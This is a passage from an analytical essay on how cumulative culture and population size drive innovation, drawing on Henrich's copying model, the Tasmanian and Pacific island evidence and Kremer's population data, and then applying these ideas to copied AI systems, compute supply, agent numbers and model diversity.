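Our ancestors seem to have spent a long time near such a limit. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. They compared these with tools made by other primates, tools made by people with no stoneworking experience, and flakes struck at random, all of which took one to six steps. Hominin tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years they took four to seven steps, barely exceeding it. After about 600,000 years ago, some took as many as 18.

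Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around that time, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists other signs from the same broad period, including hearths and wooden structures that people built with stone blades fixed to handles. The date also falls soon after the second burst of brain growth that Gingerich found, which began about 700,000 years ago. If brains and culture formed a loop, we would expect the two changes to fall close together, but both dates are too uncertain to show which came first.

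Stone tools record only part of what hominins knew, since wood, fibre and plant foods rarely survive. Even a technique with few steps can be hard to discover. Other researchers date the start of cumulative culture differently. Lewis and Laland note that many archaeologists credit *Homo erectus* with it because of the skilfully made hand axes of about 1.8 million years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence between roughly 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to use toolmaking techniques that are very hard to learn by observation alone.

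Hominins may also have been good at keeping knowledge long before they added much to it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores of early hominins. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the craft. Hominins could have passed it on without a break for more than a million years. But the record would look just as continuous if they had kept reinventing it, as Tennie's view would allow. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago and suggests that hominins may have used bone flakes and naturally sharp stones first.

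Even after culture began to accumulate, human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than things made by animals that don't learn from one another until recently, as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology*. Weaverbirds build elaborate nests, and termites build ventilated mounds. Culture's great advantage was speed, because people could develop a new kind of shelter much faster than natural selection could change a nest.

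### Threshold, slow build-up or several conditions at once

Cumulative culture can start slowly even if it has a sharp threshold. Suppose a population has just crossed the point at which it gains techniques faster than it loses them, and its stock of techniques grows by 0.01% per generation. With generations of 25 years, the stock takes about 170,000 years to double. An archaeologist would see hardly any change for a very long time and then a seemingly sudden rise, although nothing else about the population had changed. So archaeologists can't tell from the stone tools whether hominins barely crossed a threshold or gradually became better at copying.

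The animal evidence points more clearly to several conditions that had to coincide. Bumblebees can learn what they couldn't invent, pigeons can improve on earlier generations, and chimpanzees use tools that may have built up in stages. But no other animal seems to have the full combination of accurate copying, enough others to copy, a readiness to switch to better methods, and problems that reward all of these. Judging by the models, needing this combination would produce a threshold, because improvements bring little benefit until the last condition is met. The conditions probably also strengthened one another, since a group that knows more can feed more people, which gives each person more others to learn from.

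All three readings weaken the argument that animals would have had runaway growth if intelligence brought large returns. If there is a threshold, extra ability could bring little benefit below it and a great deal above it, and we can't learn how much from animals that never crossed it. If human culture built up gradually, other lineages may simply have been behind. But a gradual build-up also gives less reason to expect sudden growth, because on Yudkowsky's scale it looks like combustion, with k barely above 1 for most of its history.

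If several conditions had to coincide, the strength of the argument depends on how rare each one is. If there are four independent conditions, each present in one lineage in ten, then one lineage in 10,000 has all four, and there is a 99 percent chance that none of 100 clever lineages does. Using that figure as the chance of a block in the earlier Bayes calculation leaves the probability of low returns at about 50 percent, where it started. If each condition is instead present in one lineage in three, the chance that none of the 100 has all four falls to 29 percent, and the probability of low returns rises to 73 percent.

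Nobody has measured how common these conditions are, and related species share too much ancestry to count as independent trials. Chimpanzees seem to partly meet some of the conditions, which suggests that those conditions aren't extremely rare. Very accurate copying seems much rarer, and it is the most important condition in most of the models. The start-up problem explains why it would be rare even if it eventually brought very large benefits. The first good copier in a population gains almost no fitness because it has nobody worth copying, and it would gain just as little if it had a much better brain.

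## Whether larger populations innovate more

Once people can copy one another well, how much they know may depend on their number. A larger population has more inventors, and more people remember each technique, so fewer techniques disappear when someone dies. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* adds that groups can combine their knowledge when they meet. If these effects are large, population size explains part of the apparent return to human intelligence.

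### Lucky copies

Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) presents the best-known model of the effect. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before, such as the best maker of fishing nets. A typical learner falls short of the expert by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. But learners make different mistakes and try different things, and β measures how widely their results spread. Now and then someone surpasses the expert, and the next generation copies that person.

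The more learners there are, the better the luckiest of them is likely to be. Henrich assumes that their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The best of N copies then lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln N) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The typical copy is α below the old expert, so each new expert differs from the last by the sum of the two, and the average skill of the population moves with the experts:

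change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which gives

critical population = e^(α/β − 0.577)

That is about 11 learners for a fairly easy skill, with α three times β, and about 226 for a harder one, with α six times β. The table shows the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

| Learners | Easier skill (α/β = 3) | Harder skill (α/β = 6) |
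|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| 100 | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 10,000 | +6.8 | +3.8 |

People on an island with 100 learners would get steadily better at making simple spears, say, but worse at making fishing nets, even if they were as clever as anyone on the mainland. The benefit of each extra learner also shrinks quickly as a group grows. Every tenfold increase adds the same 2.3β, so 90 extra learners help a group of 10 as much as 9,000 extra learners help a group of 1,000.

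The model's boldest assumption is that everyone can find the most skilled person and copy them. Henrich calls this conservative, because a skill that declines even when everyone copies the best will surely decline when they don't. That is a good defence when explaining why skills are lost, but a weaker one when arguing that large populations gain, because few people in a population of 10,000 will ever meet the best netmaker. N therefore has to mean the number of people who learn from one another, which Henrich calls the effective population.

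He also considers a population in which some learners copy their parents instead of the best. By his equation, the critical population stays the same and only the speed of change falls. This version generously assumes that children lose no skill when they copy their parents, but the conclusion roughly holds without that assumption. If 226 people copying the best are enough to maintain the harder skill, a population of 2,260 can maintain it when only one learner in ten copies the best. A larger population doesn't help if nobody copies the best.

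The long tail also matters, because if the results followed an ordinary bell curve, each tenfold increase in learners would add less than the one before. The best of 100 learners would be about 2.51 standard deviations above average, the best of 1,000 about 3.24 and the best of 10,000 about 3.85.

### What Tasmania lost

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and various nets.

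Some of the difference seems to come from losses. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones then disappear from the record, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. This is consistent with the model, in which easy skills can improve in a population too small to maintain hard ones.

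About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich excludes children, the elderly and one sex (since men and women did different work) and estimates a pool of 800 to 1,000 learners for any one skill. In his illustration, isolation cuts the pool from 4,000 learners to 1,000. Under the equation, this would turn improvement into decline only for skills with α between about 7.5 and 8.9 times β. People would have kept easier skills despite the isolation, and harder skills would already have been in decline before it.

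Some archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians had little use for the missing tools. Henrich replies by pointing to the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. They lived in a similar, somewhat colder climate, but they had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

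Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, raise a more serious objection. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and mining ochre, which were all harder. On Henrich's model, they should have lost the hardest skills first.

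The evidence about fish is also in doubt, because the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich mentions this possibility and says that his argument doesn't depend on fishing. He also suggests that people used the bone tools to sew warm clothing, in which case they lost a larger and more difficult set of skills. That is plausible, but clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to find.

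Tasmania is weak evidence that smaller populations lose difficult skills. It is better evidence that isolation does harm, since an island without visitors doesn't learn of its neighbours' inventions. The Polar Inuit's loss of the kayak is a clearer case of a small population losing a difficult skill.

### Ten islands and many foragers

Islands are good places to test the idea because the sea makes it easier to tell who could have learned from whom. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, published in 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

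| Island group | Population | Kinds of tool | Contact with other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | 13 | low |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | 22 | low |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | 24 | low |
| Yap | 4,800 | 43 | high |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | 33 | high |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | 19 | high |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | 40 | high |
| Manus | 13,000 | 28 | low |
| Tonga | 17,500 | 55 | high |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | 71 | low |

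In a line fitted to these figures, the number of kinds of tool slightly less than doubles with every tenfold increase in population. The pattern also holds without Hawaii. Contact seems to matter too, since four of the five high-contact groups lie above the line and four of the five low-contact groups lie below it. Ten related societies are a small sample, though, and the Trobriand Islanders had fewer than half as many kinds of tool as the people of Yap, whose population was smaller.

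*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex tools. Population size accounted for 27 or 39 percent of the variation, depending on the measure.

Evidence from hunter-gatherers doesn't fit the idea that larger populations innovate more. Mark Collard and his colleagues have repeatedly found no effect of population on hunter-gatherers' toolkits once they took the environment into account. *Tool use as adaptation* describes their study of North American foragers, in which groups in riskier environments tended to have richer toolkits. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, a specialised tool that fails less often is worth making. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) says that all the data on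 hunter-gatherers support this risk hypothesis and contradict Henrich's model. It also objects that the model works only if some individuals reach implausibly high levels of skill. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes even the evidence from the Pacific islands.

### Who learns from whom

Vaesen and colleagues brought these objections together. They counted eight studies that had compared population with at least one other possible cause, and only two found an effect of population. One was an earlier study of farmers by Collard, who also co-wrote the critique.

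Vaesen and colleagues also criticise the assumption that people copy the most skilled. In simulations, population size made no difference when learners copied only their parents or the most common behaviour. When learners copied people at random, it mattered only within a certain range. According to several field studies, people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group that loses its experts can practise more, and can also accept a somewhat worse result, because a net that catches 90 fish a day instead of 100 may still be better than a line and hook.

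Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that children learn from their parents first and later turn to anyone who is clearly better. Among the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, most people say they learned from a parent, but young men also learn from great elephant hunters. In another Congo Basin study, people named their parents as the source of their food taboos, but by adulthood their taboos no longer matched their parents'. Henrich and colleagues also argued that skills don't always get worse gradually, since someone who forgets how to make a bowstring ends up with a useless bow.

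One field study gives the equation itself some support. Women in Tonga were trying to relearn a weaving technique that had died out there after European contact, partly by studying a tattered piece from a museum. In 2015 the anthropologist Adrian Bell found that their skill levels followed a Gumbel distribution, as Henrich had assumed. Bell's estimates of α and β made a loss of skill plausible if the teachers weren't skilled enough.

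The reply is strongest on the hunter-gatherers. The model is about the number of people who share knowledge, but the studies used the populations of local groups that traded and intermarried with their neighbours. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations. In northern California, peoples that the studies counted separately used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compare this to testing the theory on American cities, which differ greatly in population but have access to the same tools. The counts were also unreliable: Collard's source put the North Foothills Yokuts at 360 people, while another put them at 3,900. Errors of that size could easily hide a real effect. Several of the six negative studies also used overlapping data, and according to Henrich and colleagues, one contained no test at all.

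Most of the negative results therefore neither support nor undermine the hypothesis. If only the effective population counts, and nobody has measured it for most peoples, supporters can explain away almost any negative result. Vaesen and colleagues also have a good point about the positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who get better because they practise one craft all day. Their skill could produce the same correlation without any lucky copying. Henrich and colleagues see specialisation as part of the same process, because a society needs it once there is too much for one person to learn. On both accounts, larger populations have more know-how, but the gains may come from dividing up the work rather than from finding the best of many copies.

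### Nets, knots and paper planes

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown population sizes, though the groups are very small. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues put students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and had them make virtual arrowheads and a virtual fishing net, which was harder to make. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* gives the total as 366 male students. The larger groups forgot less, made more improvements and were more likely to keep both skills. Small groups tended to lose the ability to make the net and resort to the arrowhead, much as Henrich's model predicts.

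Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The best of 16 attempts will usually beat the best of 2 even if nobody learns from anyone, so the result of any such comparison can depend on whether researchers look at a group's best member or its average one.

In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied how many people each learner could study. Over ten "generations", participants learned to use image-editing software, each from either one or five "models" in the previous generation. Performance improved over the generations with five models but not with one. In a second experiment, the first generation were trained experts at tying knots, and later generations lost the skill faster with one model than with five. At the end of each experiment, every participant with five models did better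 than every participant with one.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result with paper planes in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 students build planes over eight generations. Each student in a chain first looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation, with the same time for each plane. Other students worked alone and built eight planes each.

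| What the builder could study | Change in flight distance from first to eighth generation |
|---|---|
| Only their own last plane | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | +1.21 m |
| Two people's planes | +0.22 m |
| Four people's planes | −0.23 m |

The larger groups did start with better planes to copy, and builders in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones. But the more planes people saw, the less accurately they copied any of them, perhaps because they couldn't keep four designs in mind. In Henrich's terms, going from one learner to four adds about 1.4β, but copying apparently got so much worse that α rose by at least as much.

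Fay and colleagues point out that the earlier participants could see how well each model had scored and choose to study only the best. In their own experiment, everyone had to look at every plane. The experiments suggest that having more people helps when learners can pick out the best work and ignore the rest. People outside laboratories often can, since good hunters and weavers have reputations. But the groups were too small to test whether 10,000 people do better than 1,000.

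### Why some isolation helps

In Henrich's model, more contact is always better, because skill has only one scale and everyone gains by copying the most skilled person. But many inventions combine ideas from different lines of work. If everyone copies the same leader, the population may abandon a line of work that it will need later.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, tested this with a game in which students mixed ingredients to find a cure for a virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students played in groups of six, and the best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could see each other's results. *Collective minds* explains that the other groups worked as three pairs that swapped members twice. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing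 more* (2016) reports that 58 percent of participants in the partly connected groups reached the most complex cures, compared with none in the fully connected groups.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a cure needs both discovery A and discovery B, and each separate team settles on one of them at random. If six people form a single team, they never have both. If they work as three pairs, there is a 75 percent chance that the pairs have both discoveries between them, and a swap can then combine them. Six people working alone would have both between them 97 percent of the time, but each would have nobody to learn from while making the first discovery, and they would never combine their results.

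A moderate amount of contact between groups seems to work best. In the simulations in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), knowledge accumulated most at intermediate levels of fragmentation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a similar pattern among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin who live in separate camps that exchange visitors. In one study, the BaYaka used 32 medicinal plants, and no individual knew them all.

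The virus game was designed to make one discovery alone a dead end, so it can't show how often real technologies are like that. For a single skill, such as tying a knot, full contact is probably still best. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* finds both effects in one simulation, where better-connected groups became more proficient but kept fewer kinds of skill. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adds that when many people learn from one individual, the effective population can be much smaller than the number of people. For example, a million people who all copy one teacher may produce little more variety than a village.

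### A million years of population figures

The economist Michael Kremer applied the idea to the whole of history in 1993. His model has two main parts. Each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so

growth rate of technology = g × population

where g is how much one person adds in a year. Before modern times, better technology also mostly produced more people and not richer ones, as Thomas Malthus argued. Families that could grow more food had more surviving children until there was no more food per person than before. The population therefore grew in step with technology:

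growth rate of population = c × growth rate of technology = c × g × population

where c is a constant. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Growth in Henrich's model also depends on numbers, but only on their logarithm.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years.

| Date | World population | Growth per year |
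|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3 billion | 2% |

Population growth sped up as the population rose, over some periods roughly in proportion to its size. Growth slowed after the 1960s, which Kremer explained by richer families tending to have fewer children.

His second test used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several populations that had roughly similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the people on larger landmasses should have advanced further and been able to feed more people per square kilometre by 1500, just after Columbus reached the Americas.

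| Landmass | Population around 1500 | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 407 million | 4.8 |
| Americas | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 1,200–5,000 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0 | 0 |

(The people of Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, died out some thousands of years after the sea isolated them.)

The order fits except near the bottom, where Tasmania, with Henrich's figure of 4,000 people, had about 0.06 people per square kilometre, twice Kremer's figure for Australia. This may only be because Tasmania is wet and much of Australia is desert, but environmental differences affect the whole comparison. Europe and Asia, for example, had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. With only five landmasses, nobody can separate the effect of population from differences like these.

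In 2023 the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued that widely used population estimates for the distant past, including ones Kremer relied on, are often little better than guesses. Small errors matter because Kremer used the estimates to calculate growth rates. His figures rise from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC. If the true starting figure was 2 million, the population grew four times as fast as he thought, and if it was 6 million, the population shrank. Many later estimates for the Americas before Columbus are also several times higher than Kremer's 14 million. Using them would leave the order of the landmasses unchanged but narrow the gap.

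Better figures probably wouldn't remove the broad pattern, because growth in the last three centuries was certainly far faster than in the Stone Age. But a few sudden changes, such as the arrival of farming and industry, would also produce a rough link between population and growth. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the data give little reason to prefer Kremer's steady acceleration over that explanation.

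### How much ten times as many people would add

Some models predict even larger effects than Kremer's. In *Greater than the sum of its parts*, separate groups invent tools and then combine them, and the number of techniques grows at least as fast as the square of the population. This is possible because the number of potential combinations grows faster than the number of tools. For example, ten tools can form 45 pairs, while 100 tools can form 4,950.

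| Source | Effect of ten times as many people |
|---|---|
| Henrich's equation | adds 2.3β to each generation's change in skill |
| Pacific islands | a little under twice as many kinds of tool |
| Kremer's model | technology grows ten times as fast |
| *Greater than the sum of its parts* | at least 100 times as many techniques |

These quantities aren't directly comparable, because some are rates of improvement and others are stocks of knowledge. Still, the island figures are the only measurements in the table, and they are far below what the combination model predicts, probably because most pairs of tools are useless together.

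In a 2007 study, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that an American city with twice as many people produces about 2.4 times as many patents. This seems to support the idea that larger populations innovate more, but inventors move to big cities, and every city draws on the same national stock of knowledge. The result is therefore better evidence for the effect of bringing talented people together than for the effect of having more people in total. Kremer's data don't isolate the effect of population size either, because while the world's population grew, people also gained writing, printing and ocean-going ships, which made it easier to learn from strangers.

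Larger populations probably do innovate more, but with strongly diminishing returns. The effect should be largest for hard skills in populations close to the critical size needed to maintain them, and it depends on whether people can find the best work and whether different groups try different things. Adding people who all think alike does little, because it adds little variation in what gets tried, and the same could be true of adding identical copies of an AI system.

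In Henrich's equation, individual ability can also substitute for population size. If people become better learners, so that α for the harder skill falls from 6 times β to 3.7 times β, the critical population drops from 226 to about 23, the same benefit as having ten times as many people. Even if culture explains most of what humans have achieved, a moderate improvement in each mind could have the same effect as a very large increase in the number of minds.

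## Which biological limits apply to digital minds

A digital mind is an AI system considered as a thinker that people can copy, speed up and run in many instances. (The term implies nothing about consciousness.) A digital mind doesn't have to find food or fit inside a skull, which is the main reason supporters of the biological-limits view expect machines to do what animals couldn't. But several limits on brains have counterparts in computing.

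| Limit on animals | For digital minds | What takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for the brain | Weakens | Electricity, chips and the money to buy them |
| Physical size | Weakens | Construction time and delays between chips |
| Years of growing up | Nearly vanishes for each copy | Training costs for each new model |
| Death | Vanishes for a saved model | Loss of whatever a running copy learned and nobody saved |
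| Copying loss | Vanishes between copies of one model | Too little variety among the copies |
| Slow speech | Weakens | The difficulty of recombining results |
| Slow population growth | Weakens | Supply of chips and data centres |

### Electricity instead of food

The human brain runs on about 25 watts. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre. It has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt, about as much as 40 million human brains. That is roughly 650 watts for each H100's worth of computing, about as much as 26 brains use, though one chip can serve several users at once.

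A company can buy more electricity for as long as it has the money, so it doesn't face a fixed limit like the number of hours a gorilla has to eat. Money is still a limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A company can borrow to cover such a gap if lenders expect the chips to pay for themselves, whereas an animal that kept using more energy than it took in would starve. Revenue from extra ability therefore plays a role similar to the fitness return in animals. If customers stopped paying for extra ability, construction would slow, even if the next chips could add much more of it.

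Keeping a lot of information in view also uses up computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the newest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025, running a language model like Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. So an agent that keeps 16 times as much in view needs about 40 times as much chip time for each token it writes.

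Size limits digital minds less than it limited animals. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But distance still causes delays, as it does in large brains. In 111 test runs that Epoch AI used to check its calculations, chips reached about 65 percent of their rated computing speed but only 30 percent of their rated speed for moving data. The second figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend communicating with one another.

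### Populations that double in months

The human population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely by themselves, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Computing power grew by a factor of only 2.6 over the same period, so the chips must also have become more efficient at running agents.

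*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips made from 2025 through 2027. The main limit on chip production is the supply of fast memory. With the best current models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

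An agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's, and all counts of digital workers are very rough. An earlier estimate, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, put the number at 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing, but running each copy requires hardware, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the supply of model output was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, though it called the comparison highly uncertain. If those rates continue, running copies will become scarce and expensive.

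### One education for every copy

Every child has to learn to read, but a company trains a model once and every copy starts with everything the model learned. If training costs $1 billion and the company runs 10 million copies, that is $100 per copy. Training the leading models gets about 3.5 times more expensive each year, according to Epoch AI, but developers pay that cost once per model, however many copies they run.

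Exact copying also makes each success more useful. If a surgeon works out a better stitch, other surgeons have to learn it, and some will do it badly. When further training gives a model a new skill, its developer can send the updated file to every instance. This works only between copies of the same model. A network with a different structure has to learn from text, practice or the older model's answers, and may lose some skills in the process.

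If someone keeps a digital mind's file, death doesn't destroy its knowledge. But death may have helped human knowledge grow. Yudkowsky cites the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die. A million digital copies that share a mistaken belief won't die off in this way, although developers replace their models far more often than a new generation of scientists replaces the last.

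### Kasparov against the World

People have to put their thoughts into words, and listeners have to reconstruct the thoughts. Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's 1999 online game against a World Team to show how much this limits a group. More than 50,000 people took part in the team at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars recommended moves, and a fifth master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

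Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the voters together had about 10^18 synapses (connections between neurons), while Kasparov had 10^14. The voters couldn't copy skill from their best player or give a hundred teammates the same detailed picture of the position, as AI systems probably could. Yudkowsky later corrected his account to add that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, so he could follow his opponents' thinking while they couldn't follow his. Yudkowsky accepts that this substantially weakens the evidence.

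How the World Team organised itself is more informative than the result. One of its advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of the moves people had suggested and the replies that refuted them. This saved the others from repeating work, and strong grandmasters began sending her their ideas. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Three years earlier, another former world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. Krush's tree suggests that a group can gain a lot from a good shared record, which AI agents can keep too.

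Digital minds can already do part of what Yudkowsky described. A language model turns the text it reads into a store of numbers, and in Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, the store for 8,000 tokens is about 280 megabytes. A hundred copies would fill about 0.2 percent of the memory in one rack of chips, so a hundred instances could start from the same analysis and each explore a different continuation. Recombining their work is harder because there is no standard way to merge a hundred diverging states into one. The instances usually report back in text, and another instance has to read all hundred reports.

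### A million copies in Henrich's equation

In Henrich's equation, average skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N). Exact copying removes α, the typical loss. Suppose each copy then tries something of its own, so that β, the spread of results, stays the same. (If the copies only repeated what they had learned, β would be zero and nothing would improve.) The table shows the change per round, in units of β.

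| Learners | Harder skill, human copying (α/β = 6) | No copying loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent | +1.5 | +7.5 |
| 1,000,000 independent | +8.4 | +14.4 |
| 1,000,000 in 1,000 identical sets | +1.5 | +7.5 |

With exact copying, 1,000 learners improve five times as fast as they would with lossy copying. Once copying is exact, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 independent learners multiplies the rate of improvement by only about 1.9. If the million fall into 1,000 sets whose members always produce the same results, they improve only as fast as 1,000 independent learners.

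Real copies are probably somewhere in between. If half the variance in their results comes from something they all share, such as the same blind spots, the spread among them falls to about 71 percent of β. A million copies would then improve by 10.2β per round, as much as about 15,000 fully independent learners.

The equation also implies that speed matters more than the number of copies. Growing the number of copies 4.6-fold in a year adds only 1.5β to the gain from each round, or about 11 percent for a million independent copies. But copies that compare results once a week complete 1,300 rounds in one 25-year human generation. The equation assumes that β never shrinks, so the gains would be smaller if good ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues.

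Yudkowsky also has the impression that an extra decade does far more for a field of human science than extra scientists do, though he says his grasp of most fields is distant. One explanation he considers is that each discovery has to wait for the one before it, in which case a million AI copies would face the same delay. He also blames human failings, as he did in his reply to Chollet, but he has no measurements that would separate these explanations.

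### Lost mistakes and chance meetings

In their 2025 interview, Patel suggested to Henrich that AI systems could learn from one another far better than people do, since they can copy everything they know and their population can grow almost without limit. Henrich agreed that AI "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", but he worried that such a population would lose some of what makes human groups inventive.

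Henrich said that many innovations began as copying mistakes that improved on the original, and that others came from chance meetings. He described a study of Silicon Valley in which companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Shocks such as wars, pandemics and bad weather also force people to try new things. He said he would worry about a system that was too uniform and had too few shocks.

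Patel replied that AI systems could in effect meet everyone at once, and that the false statements language models sometimes invent resemble creativity. He imagined copying a whole successful company a thousand times and testing it against teams with different cultures. Henrich thought an exact copy might fail a decade later, when everything around it had changed, but said this could be fixed "by having lots of different variants". He also said he had no strong opinions on the subject.

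Some of these losses are easy to make up for. A program can add random errors or pair agents by chance, and an AI system with millions of users gets many unexpected inputs. Useful variety is harder to produce, because most errors make things worse and someone has to find the few that help.

Henrich also told Patel that the internet has led to less innovation than it should have, and that he doesn't fully know why. He pointed out that direct flights between cities still increase the flow of ideas, perhaps because people need to meet before they trust one another. Copies of one model may not need to build trust that way. But the internet example counts against assuming that connecting more minds is enough to speed up progress.

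### How alike the copies are

If copies of a model all think alike, they won't supply that variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. Different models gave very similar answers, so mixing models from several companies may add less variety than expected.

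Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting, and people choose them too. But larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

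Repeated attempts by one model can still be valuable. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model tried to repair real software faults. It repaired 15.9 percent of them with one attempt per fault, and 56 percent at least once with 250 attempts, so its attempts differed in useful ways. But if every attempt at every fault had stood an independent 15.9 percent chance of success, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. Some of the remaining faults were probably too hard, and others may have been in the model's blind spots.

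These studies tested models that are now old, and writing a metaphor about time is very different from solving a research problem. Still, they suggest that a million copies of a model are worth far more than one copy but far less than a million independent thinkers. Developers can add variety by giving instances different instructions, different training data or different parts of a problem, as Henrich suggested.

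### Models that learn from models

Information can again be lost in copying when a new model learns from an old one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from its predecessor, then repeated the process (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model was given a passage about medieval buildings and wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

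But each generation in that experiment learned mostly or entirely from the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical case, the error after n rounds is proportional to

n, if each round replaces the old data

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if each round adds to it

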